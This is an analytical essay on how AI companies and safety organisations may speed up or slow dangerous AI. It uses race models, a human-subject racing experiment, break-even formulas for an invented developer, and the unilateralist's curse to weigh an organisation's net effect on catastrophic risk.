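None of them showed a calculation. The sceptic's reasoning resembled Manheim's imagined history, in which AI development starts later but progresses faster. Video games would still have created a market for powerful graphics chips, and as the chips became cheaper, more people would have tried large models until one convinced investors. Another participant listed researchers who would have worked on AI anyway, including Sutskever, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders.

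These are good reasons to doubt the longest estimates, but an acceleration of a year or more is still possible. Hassabis would surely have worked on AI anyway, but he might have found it much harder to raise money for a company that openly aimed at AGI.

People also disagree about whether the movement still speeds up AI. One researcher thinks it did so mainly because hardly anyone else took AGI seriously, and that persuading one more person to care about AGI should make much less difference now that most AI companies do. A critic answered that most of the newcomers are following fashion, and that the people who think for themselves about advanced AI still work out what to build next. The critic also thinks METR's founder, Barnes, underestimates how much her organisation contributes to speeding up AI. Even if the first researcher is right about the present, the movement's early effect could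 have been large.

### Provoking rivals

A company can speed up dangerous AI without making any technical advance if its product frightens competitors into moving faster. The critic of RLHF thought that ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. Frontier developers are the most likely to do this, but a nonprofit can too, for example by warning a government that a foreign rival is about to take the lead.

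The best evidence that an organisation has sped up a competitor is a change in the competitor's plans. Within weeks of the organisation's announcement, the competitor might bring forward a release date, increase its spending or shorten its safety tests, and cite the announcement as the reason in internal messages. A fast response alone is weaker evidence, because products released within a month of each other have usually been in development for much longer. Economists have built formal models of how competitors respond to each other, but an assessor still needs such evidence to decide which model fits.

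### Estimating the months

These routes become easier to compare if an assessor puts them all in the same unit, months of acceleration. A simple estimate is

acceleration = T × s × c

T is the length of the period in months, s is the organisation's share of progress towards dangerous capabilities in that period, and c is the fraction of its contribution that would not otherwise have happened. If an organisation attracted investment or trained staff, s is the share of progress that the money or staff produced.

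For the invented developer Halyard, over three years, an assessor might consider these values:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halyard's share of relevant progress (s) | 2% | 5% | 10% |
| Fraction that would not otherwise have happened (c) | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Acceleration | 0.07 months (2 days) | 0.54 months (16 days) | 2.16 months (66 days) |

The high estimate is 30 times the low one, although neither input looks unreasonable. If the assessor gives the middle column a probability of 50% and the others 25% each, the expected acceleration is about 0.83 months, or 25 days. This is more than the middle estimate because the high estimate is much further from the middle than the low one is.

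The same method applies to the argument about ChatGPT. The critic meant the $10 billion as money that would not otherwise have arrived, so c is 1. If progress rises in proportion to investment, a 2–5% increase in investment for one year speeds up progress by 0.24 to 0.6 months (12 × 0.02 to 12 × 0.05), or roughly seven to 18 days. Christiano guessed less than a week for a single year, which makes sense if extra money brings diminishing returns. With the critic's multiplier of three to five, the range becomes 0.72 to 3 months. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much more the extra money did for AGI than ordinary AI spending did, and neither side had good data on that.

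The formula leaves out several things. Progress can compound because better models help researchers build the next ones, which would make the true acceleration larger, while an overhang would make it smaller. An advance can also lose its effect over time. If a rival would have found Halyard's method four months later and dangerous AI is ten years away, the rival may catch up long before then. The same lead could matter a great deal if dangerous AI is only a year away. An assessor should also avoid counting the same progress twice, for example as Halyard's research and again as the investment that research attracted.

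If METR's graph raised investment in frontier AI by 0.1% for a year, and progress rose in proportion, a crude estimate of the acceleration would be 12 × 0.001 = 0.012 months, or about nine hours. A 1% increase would mean nearly four days. In either case, METR would have slowed dangerous AI overall if the graph also helped persuade a government to pass a law that delayed its arrival by a week.

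## Estimating the effect of one more competitor

A new frontier AI company can speed up dangerous AI through its own research, but it also gives the existing companies another rival. They may respond by moving faster and testing less, or they may follow the newcomer's example and become more careful. Economists and AI researchers study such responses with *race models*, which are sets of equations describing what each competitor can choose, what it gains from winning and what everyone loses in a catastrophe. The modeller looks for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no competitor would gain by changing only its own. The modeller then adds a competitor and compares the new equilibrium with the old one to estimate the newcomer's effect.

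These estimates follow from the modeller's assumptions. Nobody has measured how AI companies change their safety work when a new rival appears.

### When only the winner's safety matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which depends on chance, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The probability of disaster is 1 − s for the winner's s. Teams feel some *enmity* e towards each other. At e = 1 a team thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

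If no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, then

risk of disaster = 1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here μ is the highest possible capability, and a large μ means that skill matters more than cutting corners. With μ and e both at 1, the risk is 50% for two teams, 67% for three and 75% for four. If the teams dislike each other half as much, the figures are 0%, 33% and 50%.

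An extra team can also make the race safer. When each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', weak teams take the most risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. With e = 0.5 and μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. With μ = 1 instead, the same change raises the risk from 56% to 72%.

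If everyone's capability is public, the leader sets its safety level to its lead over the second-place team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose e is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, so the risk is 60%. A newcomer with a capability of 0.3 leaves the risk unchanged. A newcomer at 0.8 cuts the lead to 0.1 and raises the risk to 90%, while one at 1.5 would win with a lead of 0.6 and lower the risk to 40%. A founder who plans to stay just behind the frontier to avoid advancing it would therefore take the most dangerous position in this version of the model.

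Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found a similar pattern in a model of states racing to build a dangerous military technology. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and drastically reduce safety when they learn they are close. Races are also usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to decide the winner. One remedy is to make losing less bad for the loser. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) studied a promise by every firm to donate much of any enormous profit from AI. In the Armstrong model, such a promise has the same effect on safety as lower enmity.

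### Racing for a prize that isn't worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that must divide scarce resources between safety and speed, a choice Armstrong's teams never face. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. When more firms divide the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster when it does.

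Above a critical number of firms, achieving AGI has a negative expected value even for the firms themselves. They still race, although all of them would be better off if they stopped. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works. A catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt a firm whether or not it was racing, so it may as well race and hope to win.

The critical number also matters to investors. Giving every firm more money always brings AGI closer. According to UChicago Harris, it can also make the result safer when there are few firms, because they spend some of the money on safety. When there are many firms, it makes the result more dangerous.

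Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that "cautious public entry", in which a government project that puts safety ahead of speed joins the race, can improve welfare, but only in some environments. The project could help by reaching AGI first with a safer system, and its entry might also make private firms more careful. In their model, a private firm can have some of the same influence, because rivals should slow down if it convincingly commits to a slower, safer course. Convincing them is difficult because a private company's investors may later demand speed, whereas a government can pay for a project that never needs to earn a profit. A founder who cites the result about public entry should be able to say what would hold the company to its slower pace.

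One of the three economists, Polborn, had earlier reached an almost opposite conclusion about the number of competitors in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In that model, any competitor's technology can cause the catastrophe, and the only drawback of precautions is that they weaken a firm's competitive position. Two competitors are more reckless than one, but each further competitor makes the race safer, because slightly loosening precautions is less likely to decide the winner in a larger field. For N equally strong firms, the gain from loosening them is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 for two firms, 0.22 for three and 0.19 for four.

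That result also depends on how much the firms want to win. Under Polborn's equilibrium condition, a third firm makes a two-firm race safer only if the most reckless firm would gain less from winning than it would lose in a catastrophe. If it would gain more, the third firm makes the race more dangerous.

His model also implies that a careful entrant would not stay careful. All the firms end up with equally loose rules, and the firm that most wants to win determines how loose they are. A more careful firm would lower its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, since its rivals' technology would be as dangerous as before, so it relaxes its rules to match theirs. A founder who believes that only their company can be trusted with powerful AI may want to win more than anyone else does, and in this model that would make every firm more reckless.

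Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can release a product early or test it privately first. If the first to release gains a large advantage, both may release too soon, especially if their systems are so similar that either both are safe or both are unsafe. But if private tests reveal little, each firm may hold back and let the other discover the dangers. The model assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so it fits ordinary accidents better than extinction.

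### What a month of delay is worth

Most of these models show only whether an extra firm raises or lowers the risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates the size of the change in one detailed scenario. The scenario covers a *takeoff period*, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers.

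The *hazard* is the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is the AI's capability. The first term, h(F), is the danger of using such a system, which builds up for as long as the system is in use. The second term is the danger of training stronger systems whose properties are still unknown, and it grows with the speed of progress. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers. In the main scenario, a year of safety research adds 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. If H is the total hazard over the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H).

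Slowing down gives researchers more time to prepare for each new level of capability, but it also leaves people exposed to each level for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. In the main scenario, three firms race through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. At that pace, the knowledge gained in another month would lower H by about 0.108, and the longer exposure would raise it by about 0.026. The value of a month, calculated before rounding those two figures, is about 0.083, or 8.3%.

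One month of industry-wide delay raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 0.25 to 0.25 × e^0.083 = 0.272, so the probability of catastrophe falls by about 2.2 percentage points, from 75% to about 72.8%. In a milder version of the scenario, with a 25% probability of catastrophe, the value of a month is 1.7%, and the gain is 0.75 × (e^0.017 − 1), or about 1.3 points.

These figures assume that every firm slows its capability research during the takeoff period while safety research continues. If one of three firms takes a month longer and the others don't react, the gain in the main scenario is only about 0.7 points. A month of acceleration long before takeoff, such as the weeks that Christiano and his critic attributed to ChatGPT, may matter much less. Delay could even do harm if safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time, because it would prolong people's exposure to dangerous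 systems.

### How hard each firm races

A firm that delays by a month gets only part of the benefit but bears the whole loss. With N similar firms, its delay lowers the total hazard by V/N, where V is the value of a month. The firm loses r, the monthly discount rate, because its profits arrive later. It also loses κ(N − 1)π/N because it is less likely to win the commercial prize. Here κ measures how much a month's lead improves a firm's odds against a rival, and π is the prize's share of everything the firms stand to gain.

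Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's rule. A racing firm accepts another month of delay only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

In the main scenario, r is 0.25%, κ is 0.075 and π is 0.5. With three firms, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%. If all three firms had to delay together, none would lose its place, and they would accept any month of delay worth at least 0.25%. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, takeoff would last 69 months and the probability of catastrophe would be about 6%.

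The hurdle rises with the number of firms:

| Racing firms | Hurdle for a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

On these figures, a third firm adds 22 percentage points to the risk and a fourth adds six. The fourth adds less because the firms run out of computing power to move into capability research. They use 95% of their computing power for capability research and 5% for safety, leaving none for customers. They can do this because the model omits income from customers, which every real company needs.

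The 75% is an assumption. Gan took it, along with the 18-month takeoff, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then chose κ so that three racing firms would spend half their computing power on capability research. The size of the prize and the growth of computing power are also assumptions. The figures for two and four firms come from the model, but they depend on these inputs. With three firms, the risk falls to 49% if a lead is half as decisive, which is below the table's figure for two firms, and rises to 81% if a lead is twice as decisive, which matches the table's figure for four. An assessor who can't say how decisive a lead is shouldn't put much weight on the jump from 53% to 75%.

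The table also assumes that, at a given pace, total hazard stays the same however many firms there are. This makes each of four firms less dangerous than each of three, which seems to understate the risk the fourth adds. Gan also tried giving each firm its own fixed hazard. The hurdle then peaks at three firms and falls slightly with a fourth, so each firm may race a little less hard. Total risk still rises with every firm added, from one to five, because there are more sources of danger. Under this assumption, his other results imply a risk of about 56% with two firms, so the third would add 19 percentage points instead of 22.

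Competition matters less when the danger is lower. In the 25% version of the scenario, a common rule would cut the risk by 21 points, to 3.8%, compared with a cut of 69 points in the main scenario. If the danger is below about 11.8%, no value of κ makes three firms settle at half their computing power, because impatience and indifference to shared harm already push them past half. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, but someone who expects the danger to be that low cannot use his main scenario to judge a new firm.

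In Bueno de Mesquita's model, firms divide a fixed pool of resources, while in Gan's each firm brings its own computing power. Which model is more realistic depends on what would have happened without the new company. The company might raise money that would otherwise have gone to its rivals, or it might attract investors who would have stayed out of AI. Either way it fragments the industry, but in the second case it also makes the industry larger.

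### One firm's restraint and the White House Accord

Suppose one of three racing firms cuts its capability research to 0.06% of its computing power, the share that all three would choose under the common rule. In Gan's main scenario, the other two cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about a quarter of what the common rule would achieve. If the careful firm instead uses 10% of its computing power for capability research, its rivals use 46% and the risk falls only to 68%.

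For someone deciding whether to found such a firm, the risk without it is the more useful comparison:

| Third firm | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Doesn't exist | 53%, or about 56% if each firm has its own hazard |
| Spends 0.06% on capability research | 57% |
| Spends 10% | 68% |
| Races like the others | 75% |
| Persuades both rivals to accept the common rule | 6% |

Even a firm that does almost no capability research leaves the risk slightly higher than if it had never existed. A firm that is much more careful than its rivals but still competes with them raises the risk by 12 to 15 points. But if a third firm was going to enter anyway and race like the others, the most careful firm lowers the risk by 18 points by taking its place. A founder who says "we are more careful than the alternative" therefore needs evidence that another firm would have entered in their place.

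The model may understate the benefit of a careful firm, because it gives the firm no way to help its rivals, such as publishing a safety technique that they adopt. The models also differ on whether one firm's restraint leads others to slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that a credible commitment to restraint would slow everyone down. In Gan's main scenario, rivals barely respond when one firm slows slightly, and with a smaller prize they would speed up.

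A newcomer might also hope to weaken the race by publishing its discoveries. If every firm published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the firms in Gan's model would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. One open company can't achieve this while the others keep their research private. Its findings would also reach foreign rivals, who aren't included in the model.

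An agreement among the leading companies could have more effect than one firm's promise, depending on what it covers. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team make sure that these controls work, hire an outside auditor, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary, contains no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan concludes that it won't slow the race, because each company still gains as much by moving faster.

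The Accord could still make the race safer. If every firm in the main scenario raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power, the risk would fall from 75% to 53.6%, even though the firms would also spend more on capability research. Gan emphasises that the same safety spending under a common rule would bring the risk down to 4.1%. But a fall of 21 points would be a large effect for a voluntary agreement, roughly equal to removing the third competitor. The model can't show whether audits would lead companies to spend five times as much on safety. Outsiders may find it hard to check, since the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the audit results.

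### An experiment with human players

Real people may not respond to rivals as these equations assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2.

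A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose all their earnings from the race. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which they had made that choice, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The two main predictions, which the researchers had preregistered, failed. Players in the 60% and 90% groups chose unsafe development equally often, about 56% of the time. Their willingness to gamble in a separate task didn't predict their choices either. Players in the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development 64% of the time.

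The researchers then looked for other patterns, and the clearest was that players tended to copy their rivals. In the fullest analysis, a player who had just been safe had 1.8 times the odds of choosing unsafe development if the rival had just chosen it, enough to raise a 50% chance to about 65%. In a second analysis, which allowed for some pairs being riskier than others throughout, the odds were 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

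The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely significant, and it lost significance when the researchers excluded players' first choices. Among players who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated odds of an unsafe choice rose slightly with each step of lead.

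The experiment can't show what a third competitor would do, because every race had two. It also can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because nobody played alone. A setback hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt everyone, and few executives make decisions the way people do when £2 is at stake. If companies copy each other as these players did, a newcomer could spread good habits as well as bad ones. But a newcomer usually starts behind, and Fernández Domingos and Han think people are most tempted to take risks when they are behind.

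### When caution outweighs the added competition

How a safety-minded entrant could help depends on whether the winner alone determines the risk. If it does, as in the Armstrong model, the entrant can help by winning. Let p be its chance of winning, a the risk if it wins, and b the risk if one of its rivals wins after it has entered. Then

risk after entry = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% before a hypothetical developer, Halyard, enters the race. Halyard has a 20% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe. If its rivals don't react, the overall risk falls to 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 10% = 8.8%. But if they cut corners to stay ahead and their own risk rises above 11.5%, Halyard's entry raises the overall risk. If Halyard had only a 5% chance of winning, its entry would raise the overall risk once its rivals' risk passed about 10.3%.

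A careful company needs a good chance of winning for its caution to matter, but the stronger it is, the more it threatens its rivals. It would be most useful if it could take a wide lead without provoking them, which few founders can expect to do.

If any firm can cause the catastrophe, as in the models of Polborn and Gan, Halyard can't make its rivals safe by beating them. To lower the risk, it has to replace a more dangerous firm or change what its rivals do. The usual argument for taking part in the industry relies on the second option, because a leading company can press for rules that bind everyone, and governments may take it more seriously than an outside critic. UChicago Harris quotes Bueno de Mesquita as saying that companies may have a real interest in such rules, because common limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety.

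Gan's figures show how much influence Halyard would need. Suppose two firms are racing and would never accept a common rule without Halyard. If Halyard enters and races like them, it raises the risk from 53% to 75%. A common rule would then lower the risk by 69 points. To make up for the 22 points it has added, Halyard would need to create at least a 32% chance (22/69) that all three firms accept the rule. If it limits its capability research to 10% of its computing power, it needs a 24% chance. With almost no capability research it needs only 8%, but it would then have little to sell and might not be invited to the negotiations.

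## Adding up the effects to find when the expected result is neutral or negative

A company can persuade its rivals to accept a safety rule and still raise catastrophic risk overall, because it hastened dangerous AI along the way. To compare such effects, an assessor has to put them all in the same unit, the change in catastrophic risk:

change in risk = months of acceleration × risk per month + opportunity cost − risk removed by adopted safety work − risk removed by influence on rules and rivals

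or, in symbols,

ΔR = m × v + o − s − g

ΔR is the organisation's counterfactual effect, so a positive result means harm. The invented developer Halyard might have these values:

| Symbol | What it measures | Halyard |
|---|---|---|
| m | Months by which the organisation brings dangerous AI forward | 0.83 months |
| v | Risk that each of those months adds | 0.06 points |
| o | Risk that its staff and money would have removed elsewhere | 0.01 points |
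| s | Risk removed by safety work that developers adopt | 0.03 points |
| g | Risk removed by its influence on rules and rivals | 0.02 points |

Halyard's result is 0.83 × 0.06 + 0.01 − 0.03 − 0.02 = +0.01 percentage points, a slight harm.

Each term is a difference from the comparison world, so it can be negative. An organisation that delays dangerous AI has a negative m. The term g is negative if rivals cut corners because of a new competitor, and o is negative if the staff would otherwise have made models more capable. If Halyard helps to pass a law that slows its rivals, the delay can be counted in m or g, but not both.

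### The break-even point

The result is neutral when

m × v + o = s + g

The organisation is harmful if acceleration and lost work elsewhere add more risk than its safety research and influence remove, and helpful if they add less. An idle organisation has no effect on risk through acceleration, safety research or influence, so it is neutral only if lost work elsewhere adds no risk either.

The same equation gives the most acceleration an organisation can cause before it becomes harmful:

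break-even acceleration = (s + g − o) / v

For Halyard this is (0.03 + 0.02 − 0.01) / 0.06 = 0.67 months, or 20 days. Its expected acceleration was 25 days, which makes it slightly harmful. An assessor who used only its most likely acceleration, 16 days, would wrongly conclude that it was slightly helpful.

The risk per month is probably the hardest input to defend. If each month added 2.2 points, as an industry-wide month does during the takeoff period in Gan's main scenario, just 13 hours of acceleration would make Halyard's expected result neutral.

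The two benefit terms match Karnofsky's case for working at a frontier company. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of amazing opportunities to make AI safer*, he argues that such a company can develop cheap safety measures that others might adopt, try out policies that regulators could later require, and collect data on what advanced AI can do.

Adoption alone doesn't make s large, because developers might have done the same work themselves. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that AI companies pay for safety work to protect their brands and avoid lawsuits, and keep paying until another dollar would earn more if spent on capabilities. If an outside group does such work, it removes almost no risk and saves the company money, which the company probably spends on racing faster. This objection doesn't apply to work that prevents extinction but has little commercial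 value.

The post also argues that visible failures, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, make companies and governments more careful, and that they relax when failures become rarer. Safety work that prevents small failures may therefore achieve nothing in the long run, or do slight harm if a bigger scare would have led to a treaty. This depends on an accident large enough to move governments, small enough to survive, and followed by good laws. The post acknowledges that governments may react late, overreact or do too little. An assessor could reasonably reduce s for work that only hides symptoms, but would need strong evidence to count a successful repair as harmful.

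The formula measures opportunity cost only in terms of catastrophic risk, but some donors would otherwise have given to another cause. A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude) pointed out that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000. If an idle group spends $2 million a year and its donors would otherwise have supported those charities, their money would have saved about 400 lives a year.

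### Two organisations with invented odds

The invented figures below include a small chance that the nonprofit causes a disaster, although people comparing idle nonprofits with slightly harmful companies usually assume that a nonprofit can do no damage. The figures are in millionths of catastrophic risk, and positive numbers mean more risk.

| | Probability | Change in risk | Contribution to the average |
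|---|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit** | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| | 8% | −2 | −0.16 |
| | 2% | +10 | +0.20 |
| **Average** | | | **+0.04** |
| **Company** | 70% | +0.1 | +0.07 |
| | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| | 5% | −3 | −0.15 |
| **Average** | | | **−0.08** |

The nonprofit will most likely do nothing and the company will most likely do slight harm, as Woods expects. But on average the nonprofit raises the risk and the company lowers it, which reverses the usual ranking.

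The nonprofit breaks even if its chance of disaster is 0.16 / 10 = 1.6%, assuming its chance of success stays at 8%. The company breaks even if its chance of a large benefit is 0.07 / 3, or about 2.3%, assuming its chance of slight harm stays at 70%. The nonprofit is helpful in expectation if its chance of disaster is below 1.6% and harmful if it is 2%, but nobody can estimate the odds of such rare events well enough to tell 1.6% from 2%.

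A nonprofit could cause a disaster by reassuring a regulator with a worthless test. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* adds that groups can promote bad regulation, make AI a partisan issue or raise the chance of conflict between great powers. Most small research groups have little opportunity to do any of this, so 2% is probably too high for them, though it may be too low for a group that a head of government listens to.

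Several changes would restore the usual ranking:

- If the nonprofit's chance of disaster is below 0.8%, its average is better than the company's.
- If the company's usual harm is +0.3 instead of +0.1, its average rises to +0.06, slightly worse than the nonprofit's.
- If the company's chance of a large benefit is below 1%, its average is also worse than the nonprofit's.
- If the company has a 2% chance of a +10 disaster too, taken from its chance of no change, its average rises to +0.12.

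The last change is the most realistic. A frontier developer has many more ways to cause a disaster than a nonprofit does, so a table that includes one only for the nonprofit favours the company.

Growth can also change the result. Suppose the company becomes ten times as large and its usual harm grows in proportion, to +1, while the most its safety work can achieve stays at −3. Its average effect is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.05 × 3 = +0.55. The average becomes harmful once the company slightly more than doubles in size, so an assessment made when it had 20 staff may be wrong by the time it has 50.

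A harm counts for less if people can undo it. If people reverse the nonprofit's mistake half the time, the nonprofit's average falls from +0.04 to −0.06, and reversing it a fifth of the time is enough to break even. An evaluator can undo a mistake by withdrawing a faulty test, but a developer can't take back a training method once rivals have copied it.

### Avoiding harm or aiming for large benefits

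Woods's ranking relies on the idea that an idle nonprofit can lose only the money and labour it uses, while the harm a company can do has no such limit. Supporters of ambitious new organisations usually reason like startup investors instead. *AI safety undervalues founders*, by a founder who helped the MATS fellowship grow, recommends a "hits-based approach", backing many projects in the hope that a few do extremely well.

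A reader objected that safety founders should be cautious because their possible harms are as unlimited as their possible benefits. An investor who puts $1 million into a startup with a 50% chance of returning a $20 million profit and a 50% chance of failing gains 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 1 = $9.5 million on average. If the startup takes a bigger gamble that doubles the possible profit, the average gain rises to $19.5 million. But a safety project with equal chances of lowering and raising the risk by 20 in a million has an average effect of zero, and the average stays at zero if the project doubles both possible effects or if a funder spreads money over a hundred such projects.

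The founder replied that most safety startups would find it hard to do significant harm, since so many people are already working to make AI more capable. He made exceptions for a new frontier company and a toxic advocacy group, and wondered whether Mechanize was another. If he is right, the reader's objection applies to only a few organisations, but they include the ones ambitious founders may find most attractive.

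Funders often compare problems by their scale, how neglected they are and how easy they are to solve. *Assessment of AI safety agendas* proposes adding a fourth factor, uncertainty about whether the work helps or harms. It also recommends making many bets while limiting how much damage each can do.

One defender of safety startups thinks this kind of caution sacrifices too much. He cites "some estimates" that the world spends about $250 on making AI more capable for every dollar it spends on safety. Because safety gets so little money, he argues, finding work that could do a great deal of good matters more than ruling out work that might do harm.

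The ratio depends heavily on what one counts. The entries in *AI safety funder bulletin* add up to about $0.55 billion of giving in 2025 and $1.8 billion expected in 2026, with some double counting. Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) puts this year's worldwide investment in AI at about $1 trillion, a ratio of roughly 560 to one. But the trillion includes data centres that serve ordinary customers, and the $1.8 billion leaves out safety research that companies and governments pay for themselves. If that research cost another $2 billion, the ratio would be about 265 to one. Globaia's *Interactive Artificial Intelligence Observatory* gives a range of 200 to 1,200, depending on the method. So 250 is a plausible estimate rather than a measurement.

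Even the rough ratio gives the defender a good argument. A safety startup that spends $10 million a year accounts for more than half a percent of philanthropic spending on AI safety. If it spent all of it making AI more capable instead, it would add 0.001% to AI investment. If progress rises in proportion to investment, that would bring dangerous AI forward by about five minutes.

However, a group's harm need not be proportional to its budget. The paper on scaling laws cost very little compared with the spending it encouraged. Low safety funding also makes both a group's safety research and the research its staff would have done elsewhere more valuable. Suppose both values double for Halyard. The rise in s from 0.03 to 0.06 would on its own change Halyard's result from +0.01 to −0.02, but o also rises to 0.02, so the result is only −0.01.

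Funding may not stay scarce. The bulletin's totals imply that giving will more than triple in one year, and *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that donors could soon spend $37–100 billion a year across all causes. If much of that money reaches AI safety, the defender's argument for tolerating risky projects will weaken.

### The most optimistic founder decides for everyone

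Assessors also have to allow for who is making the estimates. *AI safety undervalues founders* observes that the sceptical, risk-averse people who notice catastrophic risks are rarely the people who charm investors and start companies. It concludes that the field should encourage more founders, but the observation also implies that founders will tend to underestimate the harm.

This can happen even if nobody is biased. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several well-meaning people who could each take the same action alone. If each relies on their own judgement, the most optimistic one acts and the others' doubts make no difference. The paper calls this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because every other bidder thought the item was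 worth less (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*).

Suppose a proposed company would in fact raise the risk by one unit. Several founders each estimate its effect, with random errors that have a standard deviation of one unit, and any founder who thinks it would lower the risk starts it. The chance that a single founder makes this mistake is 16%. With N founders, the chance that at least one does is

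1 − 0.84^N

which is about 50% for four founders and 82% for ten.

Founders can correct for this by requiring a larger apparent benefit before they act. In one version of the model, the true values of possible projects vary around zero as widely as the founders' errors. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if two founders could act, each should go ahead only if the project looks at least 0.54 units better than neutral. With four founders, the threshold is one unit.

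Even a founder with no competitors should discount their own estimate of a project's benefit. If the errors in such estimates are as large as the real differences between projects, and the average project has no benefit, the best guess is half the founder's figure. For example, a founder might estimate that a project will reduce risk by 4 in a million, when it is well established that the same resources would reduce it by 3 in a million if used elsewhere. The project appears to have a net benefit of 1 in a million, but the discount halves its expected reduction to 2 in a million, which makes it a net harm of 1 in a million.

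The model exaggerates the problem for AI founders by assuming that their errors are independent. Founders who have read the same essays will often make the same mistakes, so the chance that at least one of ten errs may be little higher than it is with one or two. A founder also needs money and staff, so other people can refuse to take part. But this is a weak check where there are many investors, since the founder needs only the most optimistic of them.

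The curse can also prevent useful action. An agreement that every company must join fails if one of them mistakenly thinks it harmful. Suppose three frontier developers consider a common speed limit that would lower the risk by one unit, and their errors in estimating its effect are as large as the founders'. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.84³, or about 40%, even if none of them cares about profit. An assessor should consider the chance of refusal before giving a company much credit under g for promoting such an agreement.

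Bostrom and colleagues recommend sharing evidence first, then deferring to a majority vote or an existing institution if people still disagree. In 1974, for example, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they had agreed on safety guidelines. The main objection is that lone dissenters have often done good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, though most of the colleagues who could have done the same would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember dissenters' successes better than their failures, and that societies used to suppress dissent so heavily that some recklessness was useful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes the dissenters' side and notes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else.

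The objection is weaker for a frontier company than for a whistleblower, because AI founders face little of the old pressure to conform and investors reward them for ignoring doubters.

### When there are good reasons on both sides

Some uncertainty would remain even if founders weren't too optimistic. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* quotes Karnofsky as saying that the odds of doing good rather than harm are probably worse than 51 to 49. He thinks the work is still worth doing, though doubt about whether it helps or harms partly offsets the size of its possible effects. If a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by 100 in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by as much, its expected effect on the risk is −2 in a million, a fiftieth of what its founder hopes for. Karnofsky suggests work on global poverty or farm animal welfare for people who want a smaller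 but more reliable effect.

One of his reasons is that almost any work on AI influences policy, intentionally or not. For instance, promising alignment research may persuade officials that the problem is manageable. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* gives a probability of about 60% that AI safety work as a whole has been beneficial so far, but warns that this estimate could easily change.

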